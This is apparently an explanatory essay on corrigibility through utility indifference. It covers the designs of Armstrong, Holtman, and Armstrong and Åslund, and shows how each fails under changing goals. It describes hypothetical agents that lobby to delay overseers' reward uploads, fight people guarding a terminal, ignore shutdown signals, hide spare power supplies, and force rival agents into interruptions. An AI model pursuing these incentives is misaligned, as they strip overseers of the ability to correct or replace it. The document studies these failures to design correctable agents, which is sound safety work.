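An unriggable block still leaves the agent open to bad bets. In Fallenstein's example, the agent makes sure that the signal goes out and offers a businessperson a deal. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over everything it owns. If the block stops the signal, the businessperson pays the agent ten times as much. The businessperson puts the chance of a block at about one in 10^100 and gladly accepts. The agent is happy with the deal too, because its credit for u comes only from the blocked worlds, where it wins, but the signal gets through and it loses everything.

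Armstrong and O'Rourke explain this behavior with a coin. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, an agent receives the same reward no matter what it does. The agent will then bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward. Mathematically, the agent deletes every history that contains heads and rescales the probabilities of the rest. They call the technique "effective disbelief" and recommend it when designers want an agent to ignore an event. With repeated changes of goal, the agent effectively disbelieves an event that happens almost every time.

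The bet also distorts the running balance. If u was worth 10 and rises in proportion to the agent's money, it is worth 110 in the blocked worlds, so the agent receives a credit of 110 although it has just lost everything. The agent starts pursuing its next goal with nothing, but the debit for that goal is correspondingly small, so it doesn't count the ruin as a loss. It can make a similar bet before the following change with whatever it has acquired by then. Bounded utilities limit the size of each imaginary win but don't stop the agent from betting.

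Changing how the agent reasons about the button might help. The Arbital article describes a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor in which the agent treats the correct probability of a press as fixed while choosing an action. The action must be stable, meaning that the probability is still correct once the agent has chosen it. In a simple version, the asteroid can leave the agent without any stable action. If the agent starts with a 10% chance of a press, it plans to press the button if the asteroid hits, because that seems to reduce the chance of a hit to 10%. But this plan makes a press 99% likely. With the probability fixed at 99%, the agent prefers to press the button if the asteroid misses, which makes a press only 1% likely, so it changes its plan again.

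Olah and Taylor's actual proposal has the agent imagine an outside intervention that sets the button and leaves the asteroid alone, so the agent gains nothing by linking the two. A commenter on Armstrong's 2017 post objected that improbability drives affect only agents that treat the button's state as evidence about other things, and that the causal version of indifference is immune. But the Arbital article reports a suspicion that an agent reasoning causally might assign a probability near zero to the actual world, because it ignores the correlation between the button and everything else. For example, if people press the button only after accidents, the agent would also plan for accidents after which nobody presses it.

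### Stratified indifference

Armstrong's own answer in 2017 was stratified indifference. He wanted an agent that was indifferent between people choosing u and people choosing v, with no failed change in the comparison and no improbability drive. The agent has a default action, written ∅, such as doing nothing. It judges every other action by the goal that people would have chosen if it had taken the default, even where the action leads them to choose differently. The value of an action a is

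E_s(a) = P(u chosen|∅) · E_∅,u(u|a) + P(v chosen|∅) · E_∅,v(v|a)

Here E_∅,u(u|a) is the expected value of u if the agent takes action a in the worlds where people would have chosen u by default. E_∅,v(v|a) is the same for v.

Armstrong tests the formula on an agent that holds a lottery ticket with one chance in ten of winning. People will choose u or v with equal probability. If the ticket wins, the agent will spend the prize on raising the chosen goal to a value of 1. If it loses, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. Under the default, the worlds where people choose u contribute 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the worlds where they choose v contribute 0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.275 (Armstrong wrote 0.525, which a commenter corrected). The default is therefore worth 0.325. Without compensation, the agent would force people to choose v, which is worth 0.55.

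In a subtler manipulation, the agent arranges for people to choose u if and only if the ticket wins, so u is worth 1 whenever they choose it. If the compensation raises v to that value, the agent expects 1 overall. Armstrong also considers compensation that offsets each change in the probability that people choose u. With this compensation, the manipulation is still worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

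Under stratified indifference, the agent leaves people's choice alone because manipulating it would lower the expected total. With the manipulation, in the worlds where people would have chosen u, the ticket still wins one time in ten, so u still averages 0.1. In the worlds where they would have chosen v, a win makes them choose u instead. The agent then spends the prize on u, so v stays at 0.5 instead of averaging 0.55. The expected total is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.325 without the manipulation.

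The formula doesn't penalise the final situation itself. If an action raised u to 1 and set v to 0.5, while an unrelated process reduced the chance of people choosing u to one in ten, the action would be worth 0.75. The agent would take it, and Armstrong thinks it should.

Relying on a default has a serious drawback. People would probably not shut down an agent that did nothing, so the probability of shutdown under the default is close to zero, and the agent gives shutdown almost no weight. A commenter described an agent that tries to judge whether people are patient enough to tolerate an idle machine and, in some cases, ignores an actual shutdown signal. Armstrong confirmed that this matched his model. Programmers who change a goal several times usually do so because they have seen how the agent behaves, and an agent that did nothing would give them no such reason. Stratified indifference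 could therefore lead the agent to disregard the corrections that programmers most want to make.

Armstrong also says the agent isn't reflectively stable, meaning it would want to change its own design. It doesn't mind which goal people actually choose as long as it can control what its future copy does. He suggests that compensating the agent could make it stable, but this would bring back the kind of compensation he was trying to improve on.

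After proposing an earlier and more complicated version of stratified indifference, Armstrong found a case where it didn't do what he had intended. People choose u or v with equal probability. If the agent does nothing, the chosen goal is always worth 0 and the other goal 1. The agent can't change how likely people are to choose each goal, or how likely each goal is to be worth 1, but it can reverse the correlation between the two so that the chosen goal is always worth 1. Stratified indifference values doing nothing at 0 and the reversal at 1. Armstrong thought the reversal was sensible, since it amounts to waiting until people's choice is clear and then serving it. But it didn't seem to fit the idea of indifference, which is that the agent should pursue its current goal without arranging the world to suit the next one.

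To get this result, Armstrong had to assume that people's choice comes first and that the action changes only what the goals are worth. If the values come first and the action changes the choice instead, the simplified formula gives 0, even though the chosen goal is again always worth 1. The agent therefore needs to know whether its action changes the choice or the values, as well as how the two are related.

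Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual also relies on a default. Instead of depending on an event that the agent could manipulate, the reward depends on whether that event would have happened if the agent had always followed a default policy. They prove that this substitute event is unriggable. For the robot at the concert, the default policy is to ask every guest for identification, so the reward for serving a drink depends on whether the guest would have received a wristband under that policy. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. This works well because the default policy would reveal the guest's age, which the robot can't change. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the method doesn't help when people want the event to give them control over the agent in the actual world. Programmers who keep replacing an agent's goal need that control every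 time.

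## How do formal models treat a goal that can change at any time?

Armstrong's rule relies on a signal that has a tiny chance of failing. Two later models don't use such a signal. Holtman lets people rewrite an agent's goal at every step, and calculates each kept value as what an agent that never gave up the goal would achieve. In *Indifference*, Armstrong and Åslund do much the same for several agents at once.

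### Markov decision processes

Holtman's model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It has five parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions the agent can take
- P(s′|s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- R(s, s′), the reward for a move from s to s′
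- γ, the discount factor

"Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there. A policy selects an action for each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the highest discounted total of rewards that any policy can be expected to collect from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) · [R(s, s′) + γV(s′)]

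The sum covers every possible next state. The agent looks for the action with the best combination of immediate reward and value of the next state, and that value depends on the states after it.

The reward function in such a process is normally fixed. To let it change, Holtman divides each state into three parts. The first, i, is the reward function that an input terminal is currently sending to the agent. The second, p, is the function the terminal sent one step earlier. The third, x, is the rest of the world, including the terminal as a physical object and the minds of the people who use it. Holtman calls i the payload reward function, and it determines the agent's current goal. The agent maximises a built-in container reward function, which determines the overall utility. This function refers to i but never changes.

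### The agent without compensation

Holtman's baseline agent has the simplest possible container function, which returns the value of the payload function. This design gives the agent two reasons to interfere with the terminal.

The agent would want to upload a function that gives it more reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives an example in which one action produces ten paperclips and another uploads a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step. The agent would fight the people guarding the terminal even if it estimated its chance of winning at only 1%.

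The baseline agent also has an incentive to keep a reward function that gives it high reward. In Holtman's 2020 simulations, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Its first reward function gives it 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while spending the remaining resources on lobbying. After its sixth action, people will upload a new function that gives −2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, but each act of lobbying delays the upload by L steps. The baseline agent doesn't lobby if L is zero, but if L is large enough, it prevents the upload altogether.

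### The balancing term

Write V(i, s) for the kept value of i in state s. Holtman's container reward is

i(x, x′) + V(p, s) − V(i, s)

If the terminal is still sending the same function as before, i equals p and the two values cancel. If people have uploaded a new function, the difference between the two values is the balancing term, which is Holtman's version of Armstrong's compensation term. Armstrong's agent keeps the sum of these terms as a constant in its utility function, while Holtman's agent receives each term once, as part of the reward for one step, and doesn't need to remember it afterwards.

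Holtman calculates V(p, s) by imagining an agent that sees the new function arrive and ignores it. No signal has to fail, so there is no risk of division by zero. In *New paper*, the post announcing the design, Holtman mentions that risk as a problem with Armstrong's formula.

A three-step version of the factory shows the effect of the balancing term. People plan to upload the electric-car function after the first step, but lobbying during that step would delay them until the run is over. The example leaves out discounting because it makes little difference over three steps.

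Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies because it earns more by doing so. If it doesn't lobby, it earns 20 from petrol cars, then 10 and 10 from electric cars, for a total of 40. If it lobbies, it earns 18, 20 and 20, for a total of 58.

The balancing term adds compensation for the agent when the new function arrives, with two steps remaining. In those steps, an agent that kept the petrol function would earn 40 and an agent with the electric function would earn 20, so the balancing term is 40 − 20 = 20. The total without lobbying is now 60, compared with 58 for lobbying, so the agent builds cars at full capacity.

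| What happens | Rewards from cars | Balancing term | Total without the term | Total with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People upload the new function after step 1 | 20, 10, 10 | +20 | 40 | 60 |
| The agent lobbies and delays the upload | 18, 20, 20 | none | 58 | 58 |
| People never plan an upload | 20, 20, 20 | none | 60 | 60 |

If people restore the petrol function after the second step, the agent earns 20 from petrol cars in the third step and receives a balancing term of 10 − 20 = −10. Its total is still 20 + 30 + 10 = 60. Holtman describes a similar reversal in the full simulation, where people go back to petrol cars and increase the risk of runaway global warming. The agent doesn't interfere, because Holtman designed it to leave people in control.

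In the 25-step factory, the agent with the balancing term never lobbies at any level of lobbying power Holtman tried, from 0 to 5.

### Why later uploads drop out

When people may upload a new function at any step, the agent's future rewards include balancing terms for all the later uploads. Write W(s) for the value of state s to Holtman's agent. The Bellman equation becomes

W(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) · [i(x, x′) + V(p, s) − V(i, s) + γW(s′)]

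W(s′) contains all the later balancing terms, so the agent might seem to need a forecast of every function that people will ever upload. Holtman proves that it doesn't, because

W(s) = V(p, s)

In any state, the agent expects exactly what it would expect if it kept the previous step's function for good.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps that remain. With no steps left, both sides are zero. Suppose the equation holds when n steps remain, and that n + 1 steps remain in the current state. After the next action, n steps will remain, so W(s′) equals V(p′, s′), where p′ is the previous function as the terminal reports it in the next state. Holtman assumes that the terminal reports this correctly, a condition he calls C1. Therefore p′ is the current function i, and W(s′) equals V(i, s′).

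The balancing term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses the action that gives

max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) · [i(x, x′) + γV(i, s′)]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that will pursue i forever, so its value is V(i, s). Adding the balancing term gives V(i, s) + V(p, s) − V(i, s) = V(p, s), which completes the induction. To extend the result to an endless run, Holtman needs a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards.

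The same calculation establishes Holtman's first safety property, S1, which is that in every state his agent takes the action that an agent pursuing the current payload function forever would take. S1 holds for any transition probabilities that satisfy C1, even if people upload a new function at every step or the agent's own actions influence what they upload.

### Who controls the terminal

Under Holtman's second safety property, S2, the agent follows the same policy in two worlds that differ only in the process that determines the terminal's future signals. For example, its policy is the same whether a committee decides what to upload or the agent can decide for itself. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking control of the signals.

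This requires a further condition, C2: given the present x and the agent's action, the probabilities for the next x must not depend on i or p. Under S1, the agent behaves as if it will pursue i forever, so its rewards depend only on x. Under C2, the signals have no effect on x. The probabilities of the possible next signals add up to one, so they drop out of the calculation, whoever controls the signals.

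C2 allows worlds in which people react to their own uploads, because i and p are only the digital copies of the signals inside the agent's computer. The physical terminal and people's memories of using it belong to x. A sensor would violate C2 if it read the copies inside the computer, but not if it read the same information at the terminal. Holtman admits that C2 is hard to express in ordinary language or to relate to physical events, and says this raises doubts about whether the agent in the model corresponds cleanly to anything people could build.

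The distinction also limits what S2 guarantees. An agent that is indifferent to the signals might still dismantle the terminal for parts, as Armstrong's agent might dismantle its button.

### Lobbying that the balancing term doesn't prevent

S2 doesn't rule out the agent manipulating the people who use the terminal. Holtman shows this by adding one more event to the factory example. If people upload the electric-car function and the agent keeps building petrol cars anyway, they conclude that something is broken. After three steps they attack the factory and disable the equipment for petrol cars. The agent can use lobbying to delay this attack too.

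The agent switches to electric cars as soon as people upload the new function, so the attack never happens in the actual run. It happens only in the calculation of V(p, s), where the imaginary agent ignores the upload. If the upload comes later, the attack does too, and the agent gets more steps of building petrol cars, counting both the real steps before the upload and the imaginary ones after it. Petrol cars are worth twice as much as electric ones under the petrol function, so the agent can have a reason to delay the people uploading the new function. The same fault would lead an agent under Armstrong's rule to hide a spare power supply in case a change failed.

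In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbies when L is between 0.4 and 0.8, but not when L is at most 0.3 or at least 1. He finds it encouraging that the incentive to lobby disappears as the agent becomes more powerful.

A rough calculation suggests why. In the imaginary future, the agent has three steps before the attack. If it spends them lobbying, it gains 3L more steps, which it can also spend lobbying, and so on. The total is about 3/(1 − L) steps, or 6 steps if L is 0.5. If L is 1 or more, there is no limit, so the imaginary agent can hold off the attack for the rest of the run without first delaying the upload. A powerful agent therefore leaves the real people alone because it could outmanoeuvre the imaginary ones, which makes the trend less reassuring than it looks. The trend also depends on how people respond in this particular factory.

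According to Holtman's post, the general reason for the problem is that people's use of the terminal may be correlated with other events that the agent does care about, and the agent's efforts to manage those events can influence what people upload. He suspects that better balancing terms exist, probably ones that use specific features of the agent's surroundings, but leaves the search for them open.

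### Bureaucratic blindness

Holtman's agent, like Armstrong's, knows that a change is coming but plans as if it will keep its current goal. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness.

In one simulation, the agent can stop production for a step to build equipment that raises its output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. This opportunity arises once, at a time that Holtman varies. A baseline agent builds the equipment only if it can make up the lost production before people upload the electric-car function. The agent with the balancing term ignores the upload, so it builds the equipment even when the opportunity comes at step 6, immediately before the upload, and then never uses it.

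Holtman compares this to a government agency that awards subsidies for solar panels. Its civil servants may know that the scheme is failing and that a new policy will soon replace it, but they process applications under the old rules until then. Companies similarly let project teams assume that management won't cancel the project or alter its aims, so that teams don't spend their budgets lobbying management. Holtman argues that this kind of blindness keeps the people at the top in control.

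The balancing term does more harm when the agent needs to prepare for its next goal. In another simulation, the equipment for electric cars breaks permanently at step 10 unless the agent stops to service it at step 3. The baseline agent services it, but the agent with the balancing term doesn't, because electric cars are worth less to it than petrol cars at the time. After the equipment breaks, this agent does nothing for the rest of the run, since its new reward function penalises petrol cars and it can no longer build electric ones.

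To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 to the petrol-car function, which applies if the kept value of the electric-car function falls below 5. The agent then does the maintenance. He suggests extending the penalty to a large set of reward functions, so that the agent stays able to do many kinds of work. But this protects only the abilities that people have thought to include, so the agent may still be unable to pursue a goal that nobody anticipated.

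### An agent that has to learn the probabilities

In the basic model, the agent knows P exactly. Holtman also describes an agent that learns P from a record of its observations and actions, and plans a limited number of steps ahead. He builds C1 and C2 into the form of the learned model, so S2 holds from the moment people switch the agent on, even if the real terminal violates both conditions.

S1 holds only in a weaker sense. The agent acts as if it will keep its present reward function, given its possibly mistaken model and limited foresight. Holtman says, without giving a proof, that the agent would behave the same way if it predicted that the terminal's signal would never change.

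A reader of the post saw a possible problem with this. If people used a terminal and it did nothing, they would notice and try to repair the agent, so an agent that imagined such a terminal might try to avoid situations in which people would use it. Holtman replied that the record would clearly show that the terminal has effects. He thought the reader was describing the incentive from the factory with the attack, which also affects agents that have nothing left to learn.

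He was more worried about agents that learn by repeating whatever earned high rewards in the past. An example is Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action directly from experience. Even with the balancing term, such an agent might try to reverse or prevent uploads, because it would prefer to return to situations it already knows.

### Several agents with changing rewards

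In Holtman's model, everybody except the agent is part of the environment. Armstrong and Åslund consider any number of agents, each with its own reward function, and allow all the reward functions to change at every turn.

In Armstrong and Åslund's model, all the agents receive the same observation on each turn and then act. A set of switches determines the agents' goals. The agents can see the switches' setting, which is bₜ at turn t. For each setting b, a fixed table gives each agent k a reward function rₖ(b), so one switch can change the rewards of several agents.

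How well one agent does depends on what the others do, so the model also needs a definition of joint optimality. The list π\*(b) contains one policy per agent, each optimal for that agent's reward function under setting b. Armstrong and Åslund leave open what "optimal" means. They require only that each agent can work out its own policy and can't improve its expected reward by departing from it. One possibility is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

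An agent is indifferent in their sense if it always follows its part of π\*(bₜ), as though the present setting will last. To give it a reason to do so, they define a corrective reward, where hₜ is the history up to turn t:

Cₖ(hₜ) = E[rₖ(bₜ₋₁) | hₜ, π\*(bₜ₋₁)] − E[rₖ(bₜ) | hₜ, π\*(bₜ)]

The first term is the reward agent k would expect if the previous setting had stayed in force for all agents. The second is the reward it expects if the new setting lasts. On each turn, the agent receives the reward given by its previous function plus γCₖ. Cₖ is multiplied by γ because both expectations begin with the next turn's rewards.

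According to Armstrong and Åslund, the indifferent policies are optimal for this combined reward. They prove it for episodes of fixed length without discounting, working backwards from the last turn. On the last turn there are no future rewards, so the correction is zero and the agent should do whatever is best under the setting in force. One turn earlier, the second term of the correction cancels the rewards the agent expects under the next setting. This leaves only what it would expect under the present setting, so it should again act as if that setting will last. The same step applies to every earlier turn. The proof also uses the lemma that two reward schemes make the same actions optimal if they give every agent the same expected total after each possible next move.

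### Cars on an icy track

Compensating each agent separately isn't enough, because an agent that is indifferent to its own interruptions can still have a reason to cause another agent's. *Indifference* gives the example of two self-driving cars training on a cold track for a race on a tropical one. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it for the interruption, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice, which it won't meet in the real race. Car2 discovers that it can win by forcing Car1 onto the ice. Car1 loses nothing, so it doesn't try to stay off the ice, and it eventually learns to do the same to Car2.

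Suppose a win is worth 1 and Car2 has a 40% chance of winning, but is certain to win if it forces Car1 onto the ice. Car2's separate compensation for this is zero, because its own reward function hasn't changed, so it gains 0.6. The joint correction instead accounts for how both cars will behave under each setting. Car2 expects 0.4 if neither car brakes and 1 if the controllers brake Car1, so its correction is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which removes the gain. Car1 receives a reward of zero while the controllers brake it, so its correction is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and neither car gains or loses by the interruption.

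These figures assume that the ice does no harm. Both expectations in the correction start from the actual history, in which Car1 is already on the ice. If the ice would reduce Car1's chance of winning to 30% even without the brakes, Car2's correction is only 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Car2 then expects 0.7 in total, compared with 0.4 if it leaves Car1 alone, so it still forces Car1 onto the ice. Car1 expects 0.3 instead of 0.6, so it learns to avoid the ice after all. The correction makes the cars indifferent to the change of rewards and the resulting behavior, but not to the actions they take to cause the change.

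El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem in which people interrupt cars without changing their rewards. Adam often brakes his car by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely so that Adam won't brake. This would happen even if each car used a learning method safe for a single interrupted agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions not affect how any agent updates its estimates of the value of its actions. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet this requirement under realistic conditions, and agents that see only their own actions can meet it if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

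In a comment on *Indifference*, David Manheim asked how designers would notice interactions that are like the one on the ice but less obvious. He saw such interactions as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that standard indifference makes agents indifferent to their own interruptions, exactly as he designed it to, and that designers have to provide for mutual indifference separately.

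Manheim agreed that the joint correction was a step forward, but he thought it assumed too much. Designers need to know a great deal about every agent to calculate the corrections, so an agent that joins later could upset the indifference of the existing agents. If designers can calculate another agent's reward function, they could plausibly hijack that agent. He also suspected that the method needs a unique optimum, and he couldn't see how to calculate stable rewards if the optimal policies depend on the rewards being calculated.

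The definition avoids part of this last difficulty, because π\* refers to the reward functions before correction. The point about uniqueness is harder to answer, because if there are several Nash equilibria and the agents expect different ones, they will disagree about how large the corrections should be.

### What the two models assume

With a single agent, the two models give the same compensation at slightly different moments. When people upload a new function, Holtman's agent is about to receive its balancing term, so it expects the kept value of the old function. The agent in *Indifference* has already received its correction, so it expects the kept value of the new function.

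Both models allow one change per step, at any step and without warning. They differ in what people can change the goal to. People can write a new reward function for Holtman's agent at any time, as long as its rewards are bounded and depend only on x. In Armstrong and Åslund's model, people choose from a table of reward functions that exists from the start, although these functions can depend on the entire history.

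Holtman's agent needs to know how its actions affect the world but doesn't need to predict uploads. By S2, it would behave the same way whatever determined the uploads. Each agent in *Indifference* must also work out what the other agents would do under the old setting and the new one. Armstrong and Åslund begin with probabilities that all the agents share, then let each agent have its own. If an agent can't see the switches clearly, it averages the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely it thinks each setting is.

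Neither model fully includes the agent in the world. Holtman places the agent's sensors and motors in x, but leaves its computer and the container reward function outside the state, where nothing can damage or alter them. He calls this computer a Platonic entity and acknowledges that a real one would be less safe, a problem he had already addressed in 2019. The histories in *Indifference* consist only of observations and actions, so an agent can influence another agent's switches but not its program. Hudson, whose model makes the agent's goal part of the state, objects that Holtman's approach runs into difficulty when the state includes the agent.

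### Later work

Holtman replaced the balancing term in 2021. His new agent plans in an imaginary world where its present reward function still determines its rewards, whatever happens at the terminal. According to Holtman, it behaves exactly like the 2020 agent, but its construction is less opaque. S1 explains that the balancing term leads the agent to act as if its reward function will never change, so designers can get the same result by making it plan on that assumption.

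*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents an impossibility result for agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. No such reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down or permanently replace its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.

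This is consistent with Holtman's theorems. His agent can upload a generous payload function, and the balancing term will cancel the benefit, but no action in his model can overwrite the container reward function. S1 and S2 also don't cover the requirement, one of five, that an agent make any new agents it creates corrigible too. Holtman describes the mathematics of this problem as still largely open.

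*Indifference* is unusual in applying compensation to several agents. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) observes that the main approaches to corrigibility, including indifference, mostly consider a single agent. It takes a different approach, based on the off-switch game, and extends it to two agents. In that game, an agent lets a human switch it off because it is uncertain what the human wants and can learn about its goal from the human's decision. Holtman's agent is always certain of its goal, but he suggests that a safety layer based on uncertainty could complement his own because the two would probably fail in different situations.

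## What happens when the changes are frequent or continuous?

Although no change is expected to alter a compensated agent's overall utility, frequency matters because the agent never prepares for its next goal. If programmers change the goal once in ten years, the agent suffers from this lack of preparation only once in that time, but if they change it every day, each day's work ignores the goal the agent will have the next morning.

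Suppose an agent makes paperclips today and will adopt the goal of making staples tomorrow. It won't give up even a hundredth of a paperclip to save steel for the staples, because the debit for the new goal would cancel the benefit, as *Proper value learning through indifference* explains. Armstrong calls this a feature of the setup but says it may be undesirable. The agent in Hudson's more recent design similarly disregards its future goal, because it chooses its actions as if it had rejected any update.

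Losses can rise sharply once the goal changes faster than the agent can complete its plans. Suppose every goal offers quick jobs, which yield 1 unit a day, and projects, which yield 6 units after three days but nothing if the agent abandons them. The agent prefers projects because they average 2 units a day. With a new goal every 30 days, it completes ten projects per goal and loses nothing. With a new goal every four days, it completes one project per goal and averages 1.5 units a day. With a new goal every two days, it completes no projects and produces nothing, although quick jobs would still have yielded 1 unit a day. At each change, the agent receives compensation for the project it would have finished.

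### Trading with an agent whose goal is about to change

Other people can profit from this neglect if they know a change is coming. In *Less exploitable value-updating agent*, Armstrong (2015) credits Benja Fallenstein with pointing this out. In the paper's example, the agent values paperclips under u and staples under v. While it pursues u, a trader sells it paperclips in exchange for staples. After the change to v, the trader sells the staples back for paperclips. The trader makes a profit each time.

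Armstrong also describes a loan in which somebody borrows £1,000,000 from the agent and promises to repay £2,000,000 tomorrow if the agent is still a u-maximiser. The agent accepts, although everybody knows that its goal will have changed by then. Like the bet with the businessperson, the loan pays the agent only in the improbable world where the change fails, and that world determines the agent's credit. The trader's scheme doesn't need an improbable event, because each exchange gives the agent more of what it values at the time.

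### The case of the 64 paperclips

A trader can repeat the scheme after every change. The following case is not in Armstrong's post, but it uses his compensation rule and a similar trader.

An agent starts with 64 paperclips and the goal of owning staples. Its goal switches between staples and paperclips every night, and each item of the kind it currently wants is worth 1. A trader will give it one item it wants for every two it doesn't. The agent prefers to trade at once because there is a tiny chance that the trader will leave, though the calculations ignore this chance.

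On the first day, the agent exchanges 64 paperclips for 32 staples. That night it receives a credit of 32 for the staple goal. If it kept the new paperclip goal permanently, it could exchange the 32 staples for 16 paperclips, so the debit is 16. The running balance is therefore 32 − 16 = 16. The next day it makes the exchange, and its expected overall utility is 16 + 16 = 32, the same as before.

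| Day | Current goal | Holding before the trade | Holding after the trade | Running balance | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staples | 64 paperclips | 32 staples | 0 | 32 |
| 2 | Paperclips | 32 staples | 16 paperclips | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | Staples | 16 paperclips | 8 staples | 24 | 32 |
| 4 | Paperclips | 8 staples | 4 paperclips | 28 | 32 |
| 5 | Staples | 4 paperclips | 2 staples | 30 | 32 |
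| 6 | Paperclips | 2 staples | 1 paperclip | 31 | 32 |

After six trades, the agent has one paperclip. The trader has gained 63 paperclips and recovered the 32 staples needed to begin. The agent would lose its property in six years if its goal changed once a year, or in six hours if it changed every hour.

A less greedy trader could achieve the same result with more changes. If the agent gave 11 items for every 10 it received, it would still have about 36 after six trades, but less than one after 44.

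An agent that refused every trade would still have 64 paperclips on the sixth day, but its expected overall utility would be no higher. Its debit for the paperclip goal is 64, because it already owns that many, and its credit for the staple goal is 32, because it could still trade. Each change from staples to paperclips therefore subtracts 32 from the balance, and each change back adds 32. On the sixth day the balance is −32, so the agent's expected overall utility is again 64 − 32 = 32.

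Overall utility is therefore a poor measure of success. It equals 32 whether the agent has 64 paperclips or one, so programmers who monitored only this figure would see no problem while the agent lost nearly all of them. It measures how closely the agent's work on each goal has matched its forecasts. To see what the agent can still achieve, the programmers would have to exclude the running balance and look at the value of the current goal, which falls from 32 on the first day to 1 on the sixth.

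Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* defines an exploitable agent as one that will accept a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss of something valuable, and discusses an argument that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is exploitable. The agent with the paperclips does maximise expected utility, but the utility it maximises, U, includes compensation for what it has lost, so the trades don't lower U. Maximising U protects the agent from losing U, but its programmers want it to protect something else.

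### Keeping money for the next goal

Armstrong considers whether any agent whose goals change must be exploitable, and says he has found no principled way to prevent this while preserving indifference. *Less exploitable value-updating agent* instead offers a "tantalising quasi-example".

The world in his example lasts two days, and the agent has £10. A machine can create or destroy a paperclip or a staple for £1. Under u, each of the first five paperclips created adds 1 and each further one adds a half, while destroying paperclips subtracts the same amounts. The function v is defined the same way for staples. The machine has a tiny chance of breaking down, so the agent chooses to act sooner when two plans are otherwise equally good.

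The agent maximises u + Xv. X is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent learns which at the end of the first day. It should create staples if X is +1 and destroy them if X is −1.

On the first day, the agent spends £5 on five paperclips and saves the other £5. A sixth paperclip would add only a half, but a pound spent on staples the next day will add 1 whatever the value of X. The agent gains nothing by creating staples on the first day, because their value is equally likely to be positive or negative. Once it learns X, it spends the remaining £5 on creating or destroying five staples. Its total is 10, the most it could get from £10.

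Under Armstrong's usual compensation rule, an agent that pursued u on the first day and v on the second would spend the whole £10 on paperclips at once. That would be worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 under u, but would leave no money for staples. The agent that maximises u + Xv keeps some money because it already values what that money could buy later.

The example doesn't depend on staples being equally good to create and destroy. Armstrong also considers a version in which destroyed staples fall to half value after the fourth instead of the fifth. The agent still saves £5 and expects 9.75, the average of 10 if X is +1 and 9.5 if X is −1.

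Armstrong says the agent will still accept some odd deals, such as one extra paperclip on the first day in exchange for the destruction of all the staples in the world. The destruction is terrible if X is +1 and wonderful if X is −1, so its average value is zero. With the numbers in the example, however, only an agent that has already spent its money would accept this deal. An agent with £5 left would refuse, because after the destruction each pound would add only 0.5 on the second day instead of 1.

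The design also has drawbacks that matter more outside the example. The agent never gives up u, so it isn't really replacing one goal with another. It must believe its programmers are as likely to want staples destroyed as created, and half the time it will destroy staples. If the programmers already know they will want staples, this uncertainty has to be false or artificial.

A longer chain of changes can also use up the reserve. Suppose the agent learns about a third product on a third day, with the same values and uncertainty. It spends £5 on paperclips and £5 on staples, and has nothing left for the third product. Its total is still 10, so by its own measure it has lost nothing, but programmers who cared only about the latest product would get none.

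A commenter on the post suggested that another version of indifference would be immune to Fallenstein's trader, but added that an agent with this version would follow a mixture of u and v before the change. Such an agent would lack the clean separation between goals that Armstrong wanted.

Two later posts also look for a remedy. *Resource gathering and pre-corriged agents* describes an agent that has no goal yet but will later receive one of many possible goals, including opposites such as u and −u. Until then, the agent accumulates resources to use once it has a goal. Its behavior depends on the probability of each goal. If most of the possible goals are tiny variations on u, the agent behaves as if it already had u. The post suggests giving simpler goals a higher probability.

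*Predicted corrigibility pareto improvements* compares two agents that collect rubies. One is still collecting them when its goal changes, while the other foresees the change and rushes to the bank before it happens. The second agent achieves more of the old goal, so it can use some of that gain to serve the goals that may come next, giving more weight to the more probable ones. This would reduce the waste, but an agent that plans around the change may also benefit from postponing it.

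### Adjusting a goal continuously

The paperclip case is extreme because the new goal conflicts with the old one on every trade. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* (Armstrong, 2015) applies compensation to a much milder change that could happen at every moment.

The post concerns agents that discount the future, as agents in the formal models do when a chain of changes has no end. Suppose an agent's goal gives full weight to results in the year people switch it on, and gives each later year 10% less weight than the year before. After about 70 years, the weight is roughly 0.1%. If the agent believes there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible, looking for a way back to its first year is now about as good an option as doing anything useful in the present. A few years later, searching for a time machine becomes its best option.

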